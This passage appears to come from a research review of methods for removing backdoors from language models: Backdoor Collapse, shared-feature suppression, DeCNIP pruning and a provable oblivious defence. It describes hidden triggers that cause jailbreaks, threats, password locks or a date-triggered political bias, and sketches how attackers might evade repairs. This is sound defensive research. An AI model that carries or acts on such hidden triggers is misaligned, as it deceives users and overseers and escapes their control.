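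In the main tests, on models that judge the sentiment of film reviews, the backdoors' average success rates fell from 95–99% to 3–6%, and accuracy on clean reviews rose slightly. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, the averages were still 41% in Mistral and about 90% in Llama and Qwen.

Planting the known triggers also changed how the original backdoor worked. In a Qwen model, disabling single attention heads in the most important layers reduced the original backdoor's success by 40% on average before the planting and by 94% afterward. This suggests that the old and new backdoors had come to depend on the same few components.

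Lin and colleagues also removed jailbreak backdoors, although the triggers they planted themselves produced only a harmless phrase. This seems to conflict with the failure of the insult dummy. The extra training term might explain the difference, but neither study tested that.

### Keeping the shared features out

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that different backdoors share. They tested three backdoors in Qwen3-8B: a jailbreak, a fixed threatening reply, and a lock that makes the model useless without a password. For each one, they gave a clean model and a backdoored copy the same triggered prompts and ranked the features by how much their average strength differed between the two models. Five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three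 backdoors.

These features also affected backdoors that the researchers hadn't used to select them. Suppressing one of the five reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and of a backdoor that gives unsafe advice by 79%. Strengthening another produced the attacker's behaviour on 89% and 78% of prompts without a trigger, respectively. The features had less effect on a backdoor written directly into the weights, where the largest reduction was 42%.

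The team then used the features to prevent backdoors. While fine-tuning a model on poisoned data, they removed the five directions from its representations so that it couldn't use them to learn the trigger. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rates of four backdoors from 89–100% to 0–9%. It had almost no effect in one Gemma model, where the success rate of the unsafe-advice backdoor fell from 32% to 29%. Backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests were also harder to prevent, probably because they use the same mechanism as legitimate refusals.

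This is a defence for someone who does the fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't show that it can repair a finished model. It also requires a suitable autoencoder and some sample backdoors for choosing the features. The effect on the models' ability is uncertain. Scores on a broad knowledge test were about the same with and without the defence, but two of the Qwen models scored about 25% either way, which is what guessing would give on a test with four options per question. A loss of ability therefore couldn't have shown up in those two models' scores.

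The approach failed on an inductive backdoor, in which a model learned to favour Israel when prompts were dated 2027. The shared features were barely active, and suppressing them didn't reliably help. Only two features controlled the behaviour, and both responded specifically to Hebrew text or to Israel. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the shared features act as a general switch into a mode the attacker chose, and that a narrow bias doesn't need this switch.

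### Damping a few neurons

Pruning removes parts of a network or reduces their strength. Simple pruning targets the weights that matter least to the model, and there is no particular reason to expect a backdoor among them. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) instead look for neurons that respond to a trigger. Their method, DeCNIP, first searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish, unrelated to the real trigger, but on average they work about as well.

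DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with a stand-in trigger, A_trig, with its average on normal prompts, A_normal. It selects a neuron with positive activations if

A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ,

where η and λ are thresholds. In some parts of the network, it also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount. It then scales down the selected neurons' weights, which affects about 0.1% of all neurons.

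The researchers tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four attacks. The average success rate of the attackers' own triggers fell from 65% to 2.5%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average success rate fell from 57% to 7%.

Some of the backdoors were easy to remove. Ordinary safety fine-tuning reduced the average success rate to about 3% or less in three of the five models. The two Llama models are a better test of DeCNIP, because safety fine-tuning left rates above 50% in both. DeCNIP reduced those rates to 10% in Llama 2 and 0.2% in Llama 3.1.

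The search for stand-in triggers also relied on knowing how often the attacker's trigger worked, which a real defender wouldn't know. The researchers accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as that trigger. Similar searches can find strings that make an ordinary model comply with harmful requests, so finding one doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

The table lists what each method needs and what it achieved in its developers' main tests. Those tests used different attacks and measures, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

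| Method | What the defender supplies | Success rate before (%) | Success rate after (%) | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | Examples of safe and unwanted answers | 47–95 | 0–8 | Scores rose, but one collapsed in a later test |
| Backdoor Collapse | Clean examples and two known triggers | 95–99 | 3–6 | Accuracy rose slightly |
| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's goal and a known trigger | 55–93 | 0–7 | Little change in two models, loss of a tenth in the third |
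| Removing shared features during training | Sample backdoors and an autoencoder | 89–100 | 0–9 | No clear loss, but two models' scores were uninformative |
| DeCNIP | Harmful and harmless requests | 30–82 | 0–10 | Loss of about 3% |

### A proof that needs no detection

Some backdoors can be removed even when no efficient test can find them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for certain tasks. Its methods need only the model's answers, not its weights. They rely on a mathematical pattern in the true labels, which the attacker can't change.

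A toy example shows the principle. Suppose that each input is a list of 0s and 1s, and that the true label f(x) is 1 if certain positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Write x + r for the list x with its entries flipped wherever the list r has a 1. Then, for every r,

f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r),

counting 1 + 1 as 0. A defender who doesn't trust a model h to label x can pick r at random and calculate h(x + r) + h(r) instead. Taken separately, x + r and r are both completely random lists. Even if x contains a trigger, the attacker has no control over what the model sees.

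If the model is wrong on 1% of random lists, this calculation is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating it 15 times with new random lists and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to less than one in a billion, without revealing to the defender whether x contained a trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues cover two broader settings. In one, a few simple wave-like patterns account for much of the true labelling, and the defender can build a new model that is free of backdoors. In the other, the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and the defender corrects the answers one input at a time, which takes less computation. These methods can't repair a general language model, because nobody knows of a comparable rule for working out the right answer to a question from a chatbot's answers to random questions.

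### Removed or only suppressed?

The methods for language models come with no such proof. A low attack success rate may mean that the training removed the backdoor, or that it suppressed the behaviour but left much of the mechanism behind it in place. A suppressed backdoor could return, as those hidden by pirate speech did when the models learned to talk normally again.

One way to test a repair is to vary the trigger. In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 2 with the trigger "BadMagic". The full trigger worked on 70% of harmful requests, and "Magic" alone worked on 36%. With another trigger, a phrase giving the current year as 2024, one fragment worked slightly more often than the whole phrase. A repair that blocked only the exact trigger could therefore leave many others working. Testers should also move the trigger around the prompt and combine it with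 new requests.

It's also important to test a repair on triggers the defender didn't use to make it. The studies of language models all do this in some form. Iwahana and colleagues, for example, planted three unknown backdoors in the same model, and removing one dummy reduced the success rates of all three to 4% or less. Such tests show that a repair extends beyond the defender's own trigger, but the researchers usually chose a dummy or a set of unwanted answers that suited the attack.

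Further training is a more direct test of whether the backdoor's mechanism is still in the model. A tester can fine-tune the repaired model on unrelated clean data and then try the original trigger again, or count how many poisoned examples it takes to restore the backdoor. If a clean model needs 200 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor and the repaired one needs 20, the repair has probably left most of the backdoor intact. None of the five studies of language models reports either test in its main results.

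After repair with DeCNIP, the model refused harmful requests containing a trigger, but its internal representations of them still differed from those of other harmful requests in the middle layers and converged only near the end. The model apparently still processed the trigger differently from ordinary text. This doesn't prove that the backdoor could return, but it is a good reason to test whether further training restores it.

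### Attackers who know the defence

None of these methods for language models has been fully tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Lin and colleagues describe one of their attacks as adaptive because it makes the model begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer, which could fool a defence that checks only the first few words. Backdoor Collapse reduced the attack's success rate from 96% in one model and 100% in another to zero in both. But several simpler defences also reached zero in one of the models, and the attack did nothing to keep the unknown backdoor's representations away from those of the planted backdoors.

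Zeng and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. They suggest that an attacker might evade BEEAR with a backdoor that moves different prompts in different directions, but doubt that such a backdoor would work reliably. Iwahana and colleagues also report no adaptive test, and say their defence has a similar weakness against backdoors whose internal effects don't resemble the dummy's. Mahmoud and colleagues say their defence needs testing against adaptive attackers, and the main tests of DeCNIP use only existing attacks.

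A defender repairing a finished model has one advantage, because the attacker has already handed the model over and can't respond to the choice of dummy trigger or perturbation. But an attacker who knows the general method can rehearse the repair on copies of the model and release a version whose backdoor survives. The guarantees that Goldwasser and colleagues proved would still hold against such an attacker, because they depend on the task and not on how the attacker built the backdoor.
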